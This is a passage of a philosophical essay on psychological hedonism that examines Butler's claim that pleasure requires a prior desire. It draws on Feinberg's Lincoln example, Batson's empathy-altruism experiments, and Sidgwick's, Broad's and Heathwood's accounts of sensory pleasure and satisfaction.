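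Tilley accepts the first step for the sake of argument but rejects the move to the second. The word "prospect" can mean a real likelihood of pleasure or a person's expectation of it. Even if there is no likelihood of enjoying a rescue that one will never want to carry out, hedonism is about expectations, and people can expect a pleasure before they have the desire it depends on. A man may know on Monday that he will enjoy winning Saturday's card game, even though he does not yet care who wins.

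Tilley mentions that such expectations can come from the testimony of someone we trust or from resemblance to things that have pleased us before. Lincoln's sister might have told him that she always feels better after helping an animal. Or he might have remembered pulling a calf out of a ditch and being cheerful for the rest of the day. In either case he could have thought "I'd feel better if I went back" before he had any desire to go back, and the thought could then have produced the desire.

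Tilley also tries to strengthen Kames's argument. Perhaps a person can expect pleasure before he has the desire, but cannot have *strong evidence* that it will come, because he still lacks the state of mind that makes the pleasure possible. Presumably some such expectations rest on strong evidence when they first arise. If so, the desire must already be present then. An expectation takes at least a moment to produce a desire, so it cannot have produced a desire that was already present when it arose.

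Tilley argues that this version also fails because past cases can be strong evidence by themselves. Suppose Lincoln had rescued dozens of animals, every rescue had left him contented, and nothing about these pigs was the kind of thing that had ever spoiled his pleasure. He would have excellent reason to expect contentment from this rescue. Not yet wanting to carry it out would be no evidence against that expectation, since he might well start wanting to as soon as he saw what the rescue offered him.

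Someone might reply that the desire itself would be even better evidence. Tilley doubts this, but points out that even if true, it would not help the argument much. The argument would then need some of our expectations of pleasure to rest on evidence of that exceptional strength from the moment they arise, and there is no particular reason to think that any do.

Tilley's answer is convincing as a reply to Kames, who thought he had a proof, but it is less satisfying as an account of where benevolence comes from. If Lincoln expected to enjoy this rescue because he had enjoyed others, we can ask why he made the first one. By Butler's premise, he enjoyed it because he already wanted to do it, and he had no earlier rescues to lead him to expect enjoyment. Other people could have told him he would enjoy it, he could have been born expecting to, or he might have helped for some other reason and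 been surprised to find he liked it. In the last case, his pleasure would not have come from fulfilling a prior desire to help, so it would be an exception to Butler's premise.

### A rescue that brings nothing except satisfaction

Nilsson asks a similar question about explanation, but claims less than Kames did. In Nilsson's example, employees want their boss to be happy. A hedonist can easily explain this, since a cheerful boss might approve their holidays. Nilsson calls this kind of gain an external benefit, and thinks hedonism has more trouble with cases where a person expects nothing beyond the satisfaction itself.

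Lincoln seems not to have sought any external benefit. The pigs were not his, and in the story nobody offers him anything for saving them. The only benefit he got was peace of mind.

According to the hedonist, Lincoln wanted the pigs to be safe because he expected to gain from it. If his only gain was the satisfaction of getting what he wanted, then he wanted them to be safe because he foresaw that he would be pleased to get this if he wanted it. But the same is true of almost anything a person might want. If Lincoln had wanted the coach to reach the top of the hill, he would have been pleased when it did, and he would not have had to get wet. The hedonist has to explain why Lincoln came to want the pigs to be safe in particular, and the prospect of satisfaction does not explain it.

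This is a real difficulty for hedonism, though not a refutation. A hedonist could appeal to Lincoln's past experience, as Tilley's reply to Kames does. Perhaps Lincoln had learned that rescues left him contented and that reaching the tops of hills did not. But then the hedonist would have to explain why rescues had that effect on him. If the hedonist answers that Lincoln had always cared about animals, that comes close to conceding the point.

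The hedonist's better reply is that saving the pigs did bring Lincoln a benefit besides satisfaction. The squealing upset him, and the rescue stopped it.

### Whether Lincoln was escaping distress

Lincoln said that he would have had no peace of mind if he had driven on, which sounds more like getting rid of a bad feeling than looking forward to a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* repeat a similar story about Hobbes from John Aubrey's *Brief Lives*, in which he gave alms to a beggar and remarked that this relieved both the beggar's distress and his own at seeing it. Mandeville wrote, more harshly, that there is no merit in saving a baby about to fall into a fire, because watching the baby fall would have caused us a pain that self-preservation made us prevent.

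If this is what happened, Feinberg's argument fails earlier, at step 2, because distress, unlike satisfaction, may not require a prior desire. Butler himself made an exception for the avoidance of pain, and the noise of a frantic sow might be unpleasant whatever the hearer wants, just as touching a hot pan is. Lincoln could then have got relief from the rescue without first wanting the pigs to be safe.

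However, the noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the coach was already leaving it behind. Lincoln expected the thought of the sow and her pigs to trouble him all day. It is harder to see why that thought would trouble a man who did not mind what happened to them. The two sides disagree about what minding is. A hedonist can say that it is only a tendency to feel bad when animals suffer, and that Lincoln's only ultimate aim was to stop feeling bad. Someone on Butler's side will say that Lincoln felt bad because he wanted the pigs not to suffer.

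Batson thought experiments could help here. If one action achieves two goals, an observer can't tell from the action alone which goal was ultimate. The researcher has to change the situation so that a person can reach one goal without the other. Batson and Shaw give the example of Suzie, who is unusually attentive to her well-off colleague Frank one morning. She may like him, or she may want him to take her to a concert. Her father then sends her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John, which suggests that she was attentive to Frank because she wanted to go to the concert. Similarly, to find out whether people help to escape distress, an experimenter should give them an easy way to escape it without helping.

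Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981) did this with 44 female students in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes the procedure. Each student watched a scripted recording, which she believed was live, of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while doing a task. In the recording, Elaine found the shocks very uncomfortable and explained that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to them. The experimenter then asked the student whether she would take Elaine's place.

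The researchers told some students that if they refused to help, they would have to watch eight more trials, and told others that they could leave. They also gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, showing values and interests either very like the student's own or very different. The similarity was meant to produce empathy. If people with high empathy help to end their own distress, they should help less when they can leave. If they want Elaine to be spared, leaving won't achieve that, so they should help whether or not they can leave.

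The results fitted the second prediction. According to Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies*, a summary for schools, 91 per cent of the high-empathy students and 18 per cent of the low-empathy students agreed to take Elaine's place when they could easily leave. The groups were small, though, with at most about eleven students in each condition if the researchers divided them evenly. Batson's group found the same pattern in further experiments that used other situations and other ways of making escape easy or hard. But when they described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even students who felt a lot of empathy tended to help less if they could leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this is compatible with altruism, since a person can want to help and want even more to avoid severe pain.

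Students who left the laboratory no longer saw Elaine, but those who felt for her may have expected to go on worrying, just as Lincoln expected to worry about the sow. If so, a purely self-interested student would also have helped when it was easy to leave, and the experiments could not separate the two motives. Stocks and colleagues (2009) tested this possibility by varying how easy participants thought it would be to stop thinking about the person in need. Empathy still went with helping when participants expected to stop fairly easily. This result, the most relevant to Lincoln's explanation of himself, suggests that people who feel empathy would often help even if they expected to keep their peace of mind after leaving, though it cannot show whether that was true of Lincoln.

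McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) later confirmed the link between empathy and helping in a preregistered study with 680 online participants. This reduces some of the worry about small samples, but it doesn't explain why people who feel empathy help.

Peace of mind can also mean a clear conscience. Lincoln might have gone back because he would have felt guilty otherwise, in which case his distress would have been about himself and not about the pigs. In another 1988 experiment, Batson and colleagues gave participants a way of not helping that nobody could blame them for. Participants could offer to take a person's remaining shocks, but they had to pass a qualifying test first. The experimenters told some of them that most students pass and others that most fail. Someone who only wants to avoid guilt can offer to help and then make little effort on a test that most people fail. Low-empathy participants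 did worse when they believed the test was hard, whereas high-empathy participants did better, as one would expect of people who wanted to qualify.

None of this rules out every selfish motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that many people believe in a God who sees everything and rewards or punishes what they do. No laboratory procedure can convince them that a refusal to help will go unnoticed. If participants believed that God especially wants people to help those they feel sorry for, they would behave much as Batson's altruists did.

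### Whether people help in order to share the joy

The escape experiments concern avoiding a bad feeling. Hedonists can also say that helpers seek a good one, and Smith, Keating and Stotland (1989) proposed a testable version of this claim. They thought that people who feel empathy want to share the other person's joy when things improve, and wrote that the concerned witness "helps in order to be happy" (quoted in Batson and Shaw). On this view, Lincoln went back because he looked forward to seeing the sow calm down with her piglets beside her.

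This explanation is less vulnerable to Nilsson's objection than one that appeals only to the satisfaction of getting what one wanted. Joy can be infectious, so seeing a relieved face might cheer someone up even if he had no earlier wish for that person's relief. People normally have to find out that their help worked before they can share the joy of it, so Smith and his colleagues held that the prospect of joy, conveyed by feedback from the person helped, is essential to the special tendency of empathic people to help. If they were right, people who feel empathy should be less inclined to help when they know they will never learn the outcome.

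Batson and colleagues (1991), in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis*, tested this in three experiments. In the first, they induced either low or high empathy for a young woman in need and then gave participants a chance to help her. Some participants believed they would hear about her improvement if they helped, and the others did not. The empathic-joy hypothesis predicts that high-empathy participants will help more when they expect the news. If they simply want her to be better off, the prospect of news should not matter.

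In the other two experiments, the participants chose whether to receive an update on the condition of a person in need, not whether to help. The experimenters first told them that the chance of an improvement was 20, 50 or 80 per cent. Someone who hopes to share another person's joy should be much keener on the update at 80 per cent than at 20 per cent, when the news is likely to be upsetting. Someone who is concerned about the person may want to know in either case, just as a parent with a child in hospital keeps asking for news when the odds get worse.

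None of the three experiments produced the pattern of results that the empathic-joy hypothesis predicted, but all three were consistent with the view that empathy makes people want the other person to be better off.

The second and third experiments are weaker evidence about helping, because wanting news is different from wanting to help. People also seek bad news to end uncertainty, which a hedonist can count as discomfort. The first experiment is a closer test, since participants had to decide whether to help. But the hedonist can reply that participants who expected no feedback may still have expected to feel good, because they could imagine the young woman doing better or simply feel pleased at having done something for her. Lincoln, similarly, would not have needed later news of the pigs to feel content about rescuing them.

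Another of the 1988 experiments looked at what people think about while they decide whether to help. Participants heard about a young woman who had lost her parents in a car accident and was struggling to avoid putting her younger brother and sister up for adoption. While deciding whether to help her, they named the ink colour of various words. People are slower to name the colour when a word relates to something they are thinking about. Among participants who felt strong empathy, those who helped tended to be slower on words about the woman's situation, such as "loss" and "adopt". Helping was not associated with slowness on words such as "proud" and "praise", or "guilt" and "shame".

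This is awkward for the hedonist, whose account requires helpers to expect some good feeling or relief. But it does not refute hedonism, because a standing desire for pleasure might work without the kind of thought that slows people down, and the reward words were mostly about pride and praise, not joy at someone else's recovery.

The Center for Healthy Minds' *Feeling the Happiness* reports more recent research, led by Sharee Light, that linked empathic happiness (sharing in others' happiness) to generous behaviour. But a person who cared about others for their own sake would probably both enjoy their happiness and help them, so either side would expect this link.

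To tell whether people want a rescue itself or only the pleasure of believing in it, one would have to offer them the belief without the fact. *Altruism and hedonism* describes such a case. A parent's only child moves to Australia and they never meet again. In one version the child lives and sends postcards. In another the child dies, but someone arranges for postcards to keep arriving, and the parent never finds out. The parent's experience is the same in both versions, yet most parents would surely choose the first. Similarly, we can imagine offering Lincoln a pill that would make him believe, for the rest of his life, that the pigs had climbed out by themselves. If he had wanted only peace of mind, the pill would have suited him better than wading into the mud.

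Sober and Wilson describe how a hedonist could explain why people refuse to enter a machine that would give them pleasant but illusory experiences. The hedonist can say that the thought of being deceived is painful at the moment of choosing, and that people refuse in order to avoid that pain. Lincoln might likewise have turned down the pill because he could not bear the thought of taking it while the pigs drowned. The handout objects that people often put up with something unpleasant to enjoy themselves later, so this reply works only if a moment's discomfort can outweigh a whole day's peace of mind. Lincoln said that he was thinking of the whole day. Sober and Wilson admit that the reply turns hedonism into a theory about the influence of immediate feelings.

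## Pleasures that no desire comes before

Lincoln's relief about the pigs plausibly depended on his having wanted them to be safe. Other pleasures seem to need no earlier desire. A woman turns a corner, smells violets in a garden and likes the smell at once, though she had not been looking for flowers or thinking about them. Broad gave the smell of violets and the taste of sugar as examples, and he thought Butler should have distinguished these pleasures from the pleasures of fulfilling an impulse.

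Broad's shipwrecked sailor satisfies his hunger without enjoying the taste. Broad paired him with a bon vivant near the end of a long dinner, who is no longer hungry but still enjoys the taste of his savoury, the small salty dish that traditionally ended an English meal.

The bon vivant is a less clear example than the violets because, although he isn't hungry, he may have been looking forward to the savoury since earlier in the meal. Broad could answer that the dish would have tasted just as good if the waiter had brought it unexpectedly. The woman on the corner had neither an appetite nor a plan, so anyone who thinks every pleasure requires an earlier desire has to explain her case.

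### Sidgwick's complaint and Stewart's reply

Cases like hers led Sidgwick to complain in *The Methods of Ethics* that Butler had overstated his case. Many of Sidgwick's own pleasures had no noticeable connection to earlier desires, especially those of sight, hearing and smell, and many emotional ones. He thought that Francis Hutcheson, another eighteenth-century moralist, had put the same argument in a more cautious and unobjectionable form.

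Sidgwick later made this claim more cautiously. In his article *Pleasure and Desire* (1872), from which the chapter grew, he wrote that many pleasures occur "without any relation to previous desires". In the book he wrote "without any perceptible relation", and claimed this only "so far as my own experience goes". This wording allows the reply that the woman may always have had a standing desire for pleasant scents without noticing it. But the only reason to believe in this desire is that Butler's theory requires it, and Butler himself objected when the selfish theorists found hidden motives behind every kind act.

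Sidgwick added that our basic desires could conceivably all be for pleasures like these. A creature that wanted nothing except pleasant sights, sounds and smells would have plenty to pursue, although it had no particular passions in Butler's sense. Butler had written that self-love would have nothing to do without such passions, but this is not a necessary truth if such a creature is possible.

Sidgwick did not think people actually desire only pleasure, and his main evidence was hunger. Like Hume, he distinguished hunger from the desire to enjoy eating, and he told the two apart by what they lead people to do. A gourmand who wants the pleasure may hold back to make the meal last, whereas hunger alone would lead him to eat right away. Sidgwick also did not think that a hungry man is merely trying to escape discomfort. He did not normally find hunger painful, and someone who only wanted to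 be rid of an unpleasant craving could try to suppress it instead of eating.

The weakness of this evidence is that it comes from introspection, and hedonists often claim that we pursue pleasure unconsciously. Sidgwick replied that once we disregard what people are conscious of wanting, we have no clear way to tell which result of an action was its aim. Eating brings pleasure, but it also keeps the eater alive, and he thought survival was a more reasonable candidate for an unconscious aim. His reply doesn't prove that hunger aims at food, but it does show that hedonists need evidence for their claim too.

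Stewart replied that unanticipated pleasures are irrelevant to a theory of motivation. That seems right about the first time the woman smells the violets.

The next day, though, she may take the same street because she remembers the smell. She is now acting on an expectation of pleasure, and that pleasure never depended on an earlier desire for violets. Surprises matter to the dispute because they can give someone a first experience of a pleasure that she remembers and later seeks. Sidgwick's imaginary creature could begin to seek pleasure in this way. Stewart's reply therefore answers the charge that the surprise itself is a counterexample to Butler's account of motives, but it does not defend the claim that all enjoyment depends on prior passions.

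### Mackie's question about pain

The example of the violets also makes it harder to avoid asking why pleasure should need a prior passion if pain does not. Stewart takes this question from Mackie's *Hume's Moral Theory* (1980).

Broad treated pleasant and unpleasant sensations alike. He listed the rotten-egg smell of sulphuretted hydrogen and the feel of a burn alongside violets and sugar. If rotten eggs can disgust a person who had no earlier desires about smells, it is hard to see why violets could not please that person. People mostly want not to be burnt because burns hurt, so it would be backwards to say that a burn hurts because it frustrates a standing desire not to be burnt.

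Broad also recognised pains that do require a prior desire. A candidate who loses an election would not be disappointed if she had not wanted to win. So some pleasures and some pains need no earlier desire, while satisfaction and frustration both do. Pleasure seems to differ from pain in this way only if we compare the satisfaction of hunger with the pain of a burn instead of with disappointment.

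This answers Mackie, but only by giving up the claim about pleasure in general. Butler can still say that satisfaction, like disappointment, depends on a prior desire, but he can't say that about the pleasure of smelling violets.

### Heathwood's theory that the desire comes with the sensation

A defender of Butler might hope to keep some connection between desire and the pleasure of smelling violets, and Heathwood (2006) argues in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* that there is one. The pressure of a massage, the warmth of the sun, the taste of beer and the smell of fresh bread feel very different, yet all can be pleasures. One explanation is that they share, or cause, a special feeling of pleasantness, and Heathwood lists Broad among the philosophers who hold such a view. Heathwood cannot find any such feeling. He thinks the common feature is that the person having these sensations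 wants to be having them.

The difficulty is to say exactly what sort of wanting this is, and he works towards his answer by way of counterexamples:

- A man cleans a cut with alcohol and wants to feel the sting, because it shows that the alcohol is working. The sting is still painful. So the desire must be for the sensation for its own sake.
- A man longs to taste a sugary cereal that he loved as a child. He gets exactly the taste he wanted and finds it far too sweet. So wanting the sensation beforehand is not enough.
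- A man wishes he were smelling roses, and in fact he is, but he doesn't realise it. He gets no pleasure from this. So it is not enough to want a certain kind of sensation while having one. The desire must be about the particular sensation.

Heathwood concludes that a sensation is a pleasure at a given time if and only if the person wants, at that time, that very sensation to be occurring for its own sake. The woman smells the violets, becomes aware of the smell, and is in favour of it, which he compares to giving the sensation a mental "thumbs up". The theory can therefore count unexpected sensations as pleasures, because it does not require her to have wanted anything before she turned the corner.

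Some philosophers object that nobody can want what they already have. Heathwood attributes this view to Thomas Aquinas and Anthony Kenny, and L. W. Sumner similarly holds that desires are always about the future. Heathwood replies with the example of a miser whose dirty car is standing in the rain. When a friend assumes that he would like it in the garage, the miser says he wants it right where it is, since the rain is washing it for free. Heathwood adds that the dispute is largely about the word "desire". He uses it for any attitude of favouring something, and people can clearly favour what they already have.

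That answer is convincing, but it makes the desires in Heathwood's theory rather different from Butler's passions. A passion such as hunger leads people to look for food. Heathwood quotes David Perry's description of someone who passes a garden and enjoys the scent without the least inclination to sniff, linger or come back. On Heathwood's theory this person desires the scent, but the desire doesn't lead him to do anything, whereas Butler's argument was about the desires that explain what people do.

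A second objection is that Heathwood has to say a sensation is pleasant because people want it, whereas most people would probably say they want it because it is pleasant. He admits that his answer is less intuitive, but accepts it because his theory explains what all the different pleasures have in common. He can still allow that a man orders a beer because he will find the taste pleasant, which on this theory means that the man will want the taste while he is having it.

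#### "Prior" and "external"

If Heathwood is right, the pleasantness depends on the woman's desire, but the desire does not come before the pleasure in time. Butler's argument about the bread included the step that the appetite came before the pleasure, which has no counterpart here.

In Butler's sense, "external" covers anything except one's own pleasure or happiness. On Heathwood's theory, the smell is not pleasant until the woman wants it, so she does not want it because it is pleasant. She therefore has an intrinsic desire for something other than pleasure. Every sensory pleasure would involve such a desire, so Butler would be right about all of them, and a hedonist who accepted Heathwood's theory would contradict himself.

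But this victory would be mostly verbal. The hedonist can say that a sensation a person welcomes for its own sake is just what he meant by a pleasure. In one of Heathwood's own examples, a man wants to go into a pub so that he can buy a beer, to buy it so that he can drink it, and to drink it so that he can taste it. He has no further reason for wanting to taste it. Few hedonists would object to a chain of reasons that ends in a man's own sensations. Butler wanted to show that people desire food, fame and their neighbour's good for their own sake, and Heathwood's theory doesn't support that.

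### Newborns and sugar

The taste of sugar suits experiment better than the smell of violets, because researchers can give sugar to people who have hardly tasted anything. *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities* (1983) describes a study in which researchers gave 23 newborn babies distilled water, weak and strong solutions of sugar and of urea, and bitter quinine. They filmed the babies' faces and analysed the films double-blind. Some facial movements occurred with every liquid, including the water. Others consistently accompanied a particular kind of taste, and became more common when the solution was stronger. Within limits, the face was an accurate guide to what the baby had tasted and how strong it was.

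These reactions do not depend on having learned what food is. In *Evolutionary Heritage*, King reports that Steiner and Glaser (1995) observed the reactions in 27 infants before their first feed. Great apes, gibbons and humans of various ages reacted to sweet and bitter tastes in almost identical ways. King infers that the species probably share an inherited mechanism.

A baby that has never fed makes one face for sugar and another for quinine. It has no memory of enjoying sugar that could make it want some. It may still be hungry, so these results do not rule out an inborn appetite, but hunger alone would not explain the two different faces. The difference seems to come from the tastes and from how the baby's nervous system responds to them. Butler wrote of a "prior suitableness" between a thing and a passion. Sugar clearly has a prior suitableness to a newborn's tongue, but that does not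 require the baby to want sugar.

It is also uncertain how much a baby's face shows about what it feels. *Pleasure of the brain*, by the psychologist Kent Berridge, distinguishes people's ratings of their conscious pleasure from behavioural reactions such as facial expressions, and warns that no single measure can answer every question about pleasure. The experiments are good evidence that a liking or disliking reaction to taste comes before learning. They are weaker evidence that the baby consciously enjoys the sugar, because newborns can't give ratings.

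If a baby does enjoy sweetness, Heathwood could account for it. He sees no reason to deny that animals have desires if we believe they can feel pleasure and pain, and points out that we readily explain why a rat runs to a trap by saying it wants the cheese. A baby might similarly come to want the sweetness while tasting it. The experiments don't test this, since the baby's expression would be the same whether it wanted the sensation or simply found it pleasant.

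Sidgwick considered the idea that our earliest impulses were all directed at pleasure and that our other desires grew out of them. He found no evidence for it, and thought that children act more from instinct than adults do and aim less at pleasure. He also thought that knowing how our desires began would do little to settle his own question, which was what people want now.

### Sweetness after a dose of glucose

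The newborn experiments suggest that sugar is pleasant from the start. Experiments by the physiologist Michel Cabanac suggest that its pleasantness depends on the state of the body. He reported in 1971 that people who find a sweet liquid pleasant can find the same liquid unpleasant after a large dose of glucose. He coined the word "alliesthesia" for such changes and applied it to temperature as well as taste. Warm water can feel delightful to someone who is chilled and unpleasant to someone who is overheated.

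According to Bedard (1989), Cabanac and Duclaux found that a dose of glucose reduced people's liking for the taste of glucose but not for the taste of salt. This suggests that the glucose did not simply make them feel sick. It may also help to explain Broad's bon vivant. A man who has just finished his pudding might care little for anything sweet and still enjoy a salty savoury.

Another worry is that people who know they have just taken a lot of sugar may decide that they ought not to enjoy any more. Berridge (1991), in *Modulation of Taste Affect by Hunger, Caloric Satiety, and Sensory-Specific Satiety*, therefore looked for the effect in rats, which presumably do not reason about their own enjoyment. He recorded their facial and bodily reactions to sweet, bittersweet and plain liquids in five states ranging from hungry to full. Hunger and fullness changed how often the rats showed positive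 reactions, but not how often they showed aversive ones, so fullness made the taste less attractive without making it disgusting. The change therefore does not seem to depend on subjects' views about what they ought to enjoy.

Berridge also reports that long-term dieting prevented the change in people, so their last dose of glucose was evidently not the only thing that mattered. A dieter who has just taken in plenty of sugar may still be short of energy overall, and her liking for sweetness seems to reflect that longer shortage.

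These results fit Butler's view better than the violets example did. They show that a pleasant taste can depend on the taster's prior condition, and that this condition corresponds to the thing tasted. Sugar pleases people who lack it and stops pleasing them once they have had plenty. If the lack counts as a desire, the pleasure of tasting sugar is an example of Butler's premise instead of an exception to it.

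### Whether a bodily need is a desire

There are good reasons to think that a bodily need doesn't count as a desire. A sailor may need vitamin C for weeks without wanting anything in particular, and he may never have heard of the vitamin. His need is a fact about what his body lacks. A desire is directed at something, and it usually inclines the person to get it if he believes he can.

Broad noted that the word "hunger" can mean either certain bodily sensations that a lack of food usually causes or the impulse to eat that generally accompanies them. He thought Butler meant the impulse, which the lack of food excites. Sidgwick's article similarly describes hunger and thirst as impulses due to bodily needs "representing themselves in consciousness". A need that never reached consciousness would not be an appetite in this sense.

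The premise would be much less useful if "desire" were widened so that any bodily lack counted as a desire for whatever would remedy it. The broad meaning that Jackson gave to Butler's word "affection" might encourage this wider usage. A hedonist has no reason to deny that people's bodies need sugar, and calling that need a desire gives him no reason to change his mind about what people ultimately *want*.

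Cabanac's results also fit a sequence that hedonists would like. On Butler's account, a lack of food makes people want food, and they enjoy the food because they wanted it:

lack of food → desire for food → eating → pleasure

A hedonist could say that the lack of food makes food taste better, and that people eat because they expect to enjoy the taste:

lack of food → food becomes pleasant → expectation of pleasure → desire for food → eating

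Cabanac's interpretation was closer to this second sequence. He thought the change in pleasantness was enough to motivate eating, so a person who pursues pleasant tastes will generally end up eating what the body needs. The glucose experiments cannot show which sequence is correct, because they measure how much people like a taste, not why they eat. Telling the two apart would require an animal that wants something before it has had any chance to enjoy it, and researchers have looked for this in salt-starved rats.

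Both sequences might also occur in one person. A man may eat because he is hungry, and then take a second helping because the first was so good.

### How much of the premise is left

Butler's premise can still apply to the pleasure of satisfying a desire, but it cannot apply to the pleasantness of smells, tastes and warmth, whether Broad or Heathwood is right about them. It therefore only partly fits Butler's own example of food, because it applies to the pleasure of satisfying hunger but not to the taste of the bread.

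The narrowed premise is close to being true by definition, but it also implies that people do get satisfaction from fulfilling their desires. Heathwood, for example, describes being pleased that the Red Sox had won the World Series while feeling no pleasant sensations. His pleasure was not like a sweet taste, and it is hard to explain without supposing that he had wanted them to win.

This narrowing hurts Butler's objection more than Stewart's reply suggests, because it lets hedonists explain how desires for other things could begin. Suppose a baby tastes milk for the first time and likes the sweetness. It learns that milk comes from a bottle, begins to want the bottle for the sake of the sweetness, and is pleased when the bottle appears. This pleasure depends on a prior desire for the bottle, as the narrowed premise requires, but the baby wants only the sweetness for its own sake. If all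 pleasure required a prior desire for an external thing, hedonists could not give this explanation, because the first taste of milk would not please a baby that did not already want milk.

The narrowed premise is more useful where there is no pleasant sensation to start from. Sidgwick mentions men who gave up every enjoyment, and even their lives, for fame after death that they did not expect to be there to enjoy. A hedonist will probably say that such a man enjoys imagining his fame while he is alive. But imagining strangers admiring him a century from now would hardly please him if he did not care what they thought, so this pleasure seems to depend on his already wanting to be admired. The hedonist then has to explain that desire without relying on the pleasure it makes possible. He might trace it to childhood, when praise came with hugs and sweets. The desire may well have started that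 way, but as Sidgwick pointed out, what causes a desire is a separate question from what is desired.

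## A person who wants only happiness

Feinberg invented a man called Jones who has an overwhelming passion for his own happiness and no other desire. Jones has no curiosity, so science, mathematics and philosophy do not interest him. Mountains and oceans do not move him, novels bore him, and music is just noise to him. He neither plays nor watches any sport. He thinks conversation is a waste of time, and he takes no interest in the other sex, politics, religion or the misery of millions of people. He has no talent for any craft or trade and does not regret it.

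Feinberg thought that Jones, who wants only happiness, was bound to fail to find it. He argued that happy people are those who successfully pursue things like knowledge, power, victory or service to others, and Jones wants none of these for its own sake. Feinberg concluded that if happiness requires desires for things other than happiness, anyone who has ever been happy must have had such desires, so psychological hedonism is false.

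### Unhappy in practice, or unable to be satisfied

Feinberg first claimed that a man like Jones would in practice be unhappy, since people who chase happiness are "the least likely to find it". Within a few lines he moved to a different claim, that Jones could not have any satisfaction because he wants nothing that could satisfy him. He ended by claiming that for such a person "pleasure can never come".

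The first claim is familiar advice, known as the paradox of hedonism. Mill came to believe it after a period of depression, and wrote that if you ask yourself whether you are happy, "you cease to be so". Dietz (2018), in *Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism*, discusses two common explanations. People may be bad at predicting what will make them happy, or the greatest pleasures may come from things like friendship, which a person who cares only about his own pleasure can't really have. Both explanations rest on facts about human beings, so a creature with better foresight or different tastes might escape the problem. Sidgwick thought the paradox hardly affects passive bodily pleasures, and wrote in the *Methods of Ethics* that people usually reach their greatest happiness by an "alternating rhythm" of attending to themselves and to other things.

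A hedonist can accept all this, because hedonism is a claim about what people want, not about how good they are at getting it. The second claim is more threatening, and it is the one that Butler made. As Dietz (2021), in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, quotes him, Butler held that if self-love "wholly engrosses us", there can be "absolutely no such thing at all as happiness". The argument against hedonism then goes:

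1. Someone who wanted only satisfaction would have nothing to get that could satisfy him.
2. People do sometimes feel satisfaction.
3. So people want something other than satisfaction.

Sober's objection applies here too, since people might want the other things only as a means to pleasure. Feinberg ruled this out for Jones, writing that a person who values other things only as a means to his own pleasant states of mind will not get the pleasure. His argument about Lincoln depended on the same claim about derived desires, and he did not argue for it in either place.

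### Feinberg's dilemma

Feinberg also argued that hedonism fails whichever kind of pleasure the hedonist has in mind. If the hedonist means sensory pleasure, Feinberg thought, experience shows that he is wrong. When Feinberg was very hungry, he usually wanted to eat *this* steak and *these* potatoes. He wanted the taste for its own sake mainly when he went to an exotic and expensive restaurant. He sometimes took a hot bath for the pleasure of it, but people also take baths to get clean, to please others or from habit. A few rich gourmets may eat only for the taste, but hedonism implies that everyone does. His other counterexamples were the Christian martyrs who faced the lions, and Russian soldiers at Stalingrad who set themselves on fire and threw themselves onto German tanks.

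The steak example is weak evidence because, like Sidgwick's remarks on hunger, it relies on introspection. The soldiers are much harder for a hedonist to explain. A hedonist can reply that people also want to avoid pain, and that a soldier might have found the thought of surrender unbearable. But that pain is not a physical sensation, and burning to death is about as painful as a sensation can be. It is hard to believe that people ultimately care only about physical sensations.

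If the hedonist means satisfaction instead, Feinberg thought that he could not even state his theory. The theory is that everyone wants only satisfaction, and satisfaction comes from getting something one wants. When we ask what that something is, the only available answer is "satisfaction", and we have to ask the same question again. Written out, the desire becomes:

a desire for the satisfaction of my desire for the satisfaction of my desire for the satisfaction of … and so on without end.

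The hedonist does not have to choose between the two meanings of "pleasure". Feinberg took his definition of hedonism from Broad's essay *Egoism as a Theory of Human Motives* (1950). On this definition, a person's only ultimate desire is "to get or to prolong pleasant experiences" and to avoid or cut short unpleasant ones. Tasting sugar is a pleasant experience, and so is hearing that a sister's ship has docked. A hedonist who adopts this definition can hold that people want both kinds of experience, so Feinberg's dilemma works only against someone who insists that all pleasure is of one kind.

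### Testing the regress

Feinberg said that a desire only for satisfaction would be "wholly vacuous and infinitely self-defeating". His claim is easier to assess if we start with fulfilment and leave feelings aside.

Suppose that Jones's only desire is that his desires come true. Since he has no others, this desire comes true if and only if it comes true. We can suppose without contradiction either that it does or that it doesn't, and nothing else in the world could determine which.

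The sentence "This sentence is true" has the same defect. We can suppose that it is true or that it is false without contradicting ourselves, but there is nothing we could check to find out which it is. "This sentence is false" is worse, because if we suppose that it is true, it turns out false, and vice versa. Jones would have a desire like that if all he wanted was for none of his desires to come true. His actual desire is empty, as Feinberg said, but it isn't self-defeating.

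Now give Jones one more desire, that it should rain on his garden tomorrow. How much this helps depends on exactly what he wanted in the first place:

| What Jones wants, besides rain | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of his desires to come true, counting this one | He gets it | Nothing decides whether he gets it |
| All of his desires to come true, counting this one | Nothing decides whether he gets it | He does not get it |
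| All of his *other* desires to come true | He gets it | He does not get it |

A person who says "I just want to get what I want" presumably means his other desires, as in the last row. On that reading, a single desire about the weather is enough to keep his wish from being empty. The regress arises only when a person wants nothing except satisfaction.

### Wanting the feeling

Wanting the feeling of satisfaction raises a similar problem, which Dietz describes as a circle of explanation. If pleasure requires getting what one wants, Jones can have pleasure only because he gets what he wants. But he wants pleasure, so he can get what he wants only because he has pleasure. Each fact would have to explain the other, and explanations are not normally circular.

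Dietz then points out that people can be pleased when they have not got what they wanted, as long as they believe they have. Al Gore may have been briefly happy in 2000 because he believed he had won the presidential election. Heathwood, in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, allows for such cases by holding that pleasure is the "subjective satisfaction of desire". Dietz adopts a weaker condition based on Heathwood's view, that a person is pleased only if, and because, he wants something for its own sake and believes he is getting it.

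Under this condition, Jones might still be able to get pleasure by convincing himself that he has it or will have it. He would then believe that he was getting the one thing he wanted, which might please him and so make his belief true. If he did not believe it, he would get no pleasure, so his disbelief would also be correct. Both belief and disbelief would be consistent, just as "This sentence is true" can consistently be called true or false. Feinberg's claim that pleasure can *never* come to such a person is therefore too strong.

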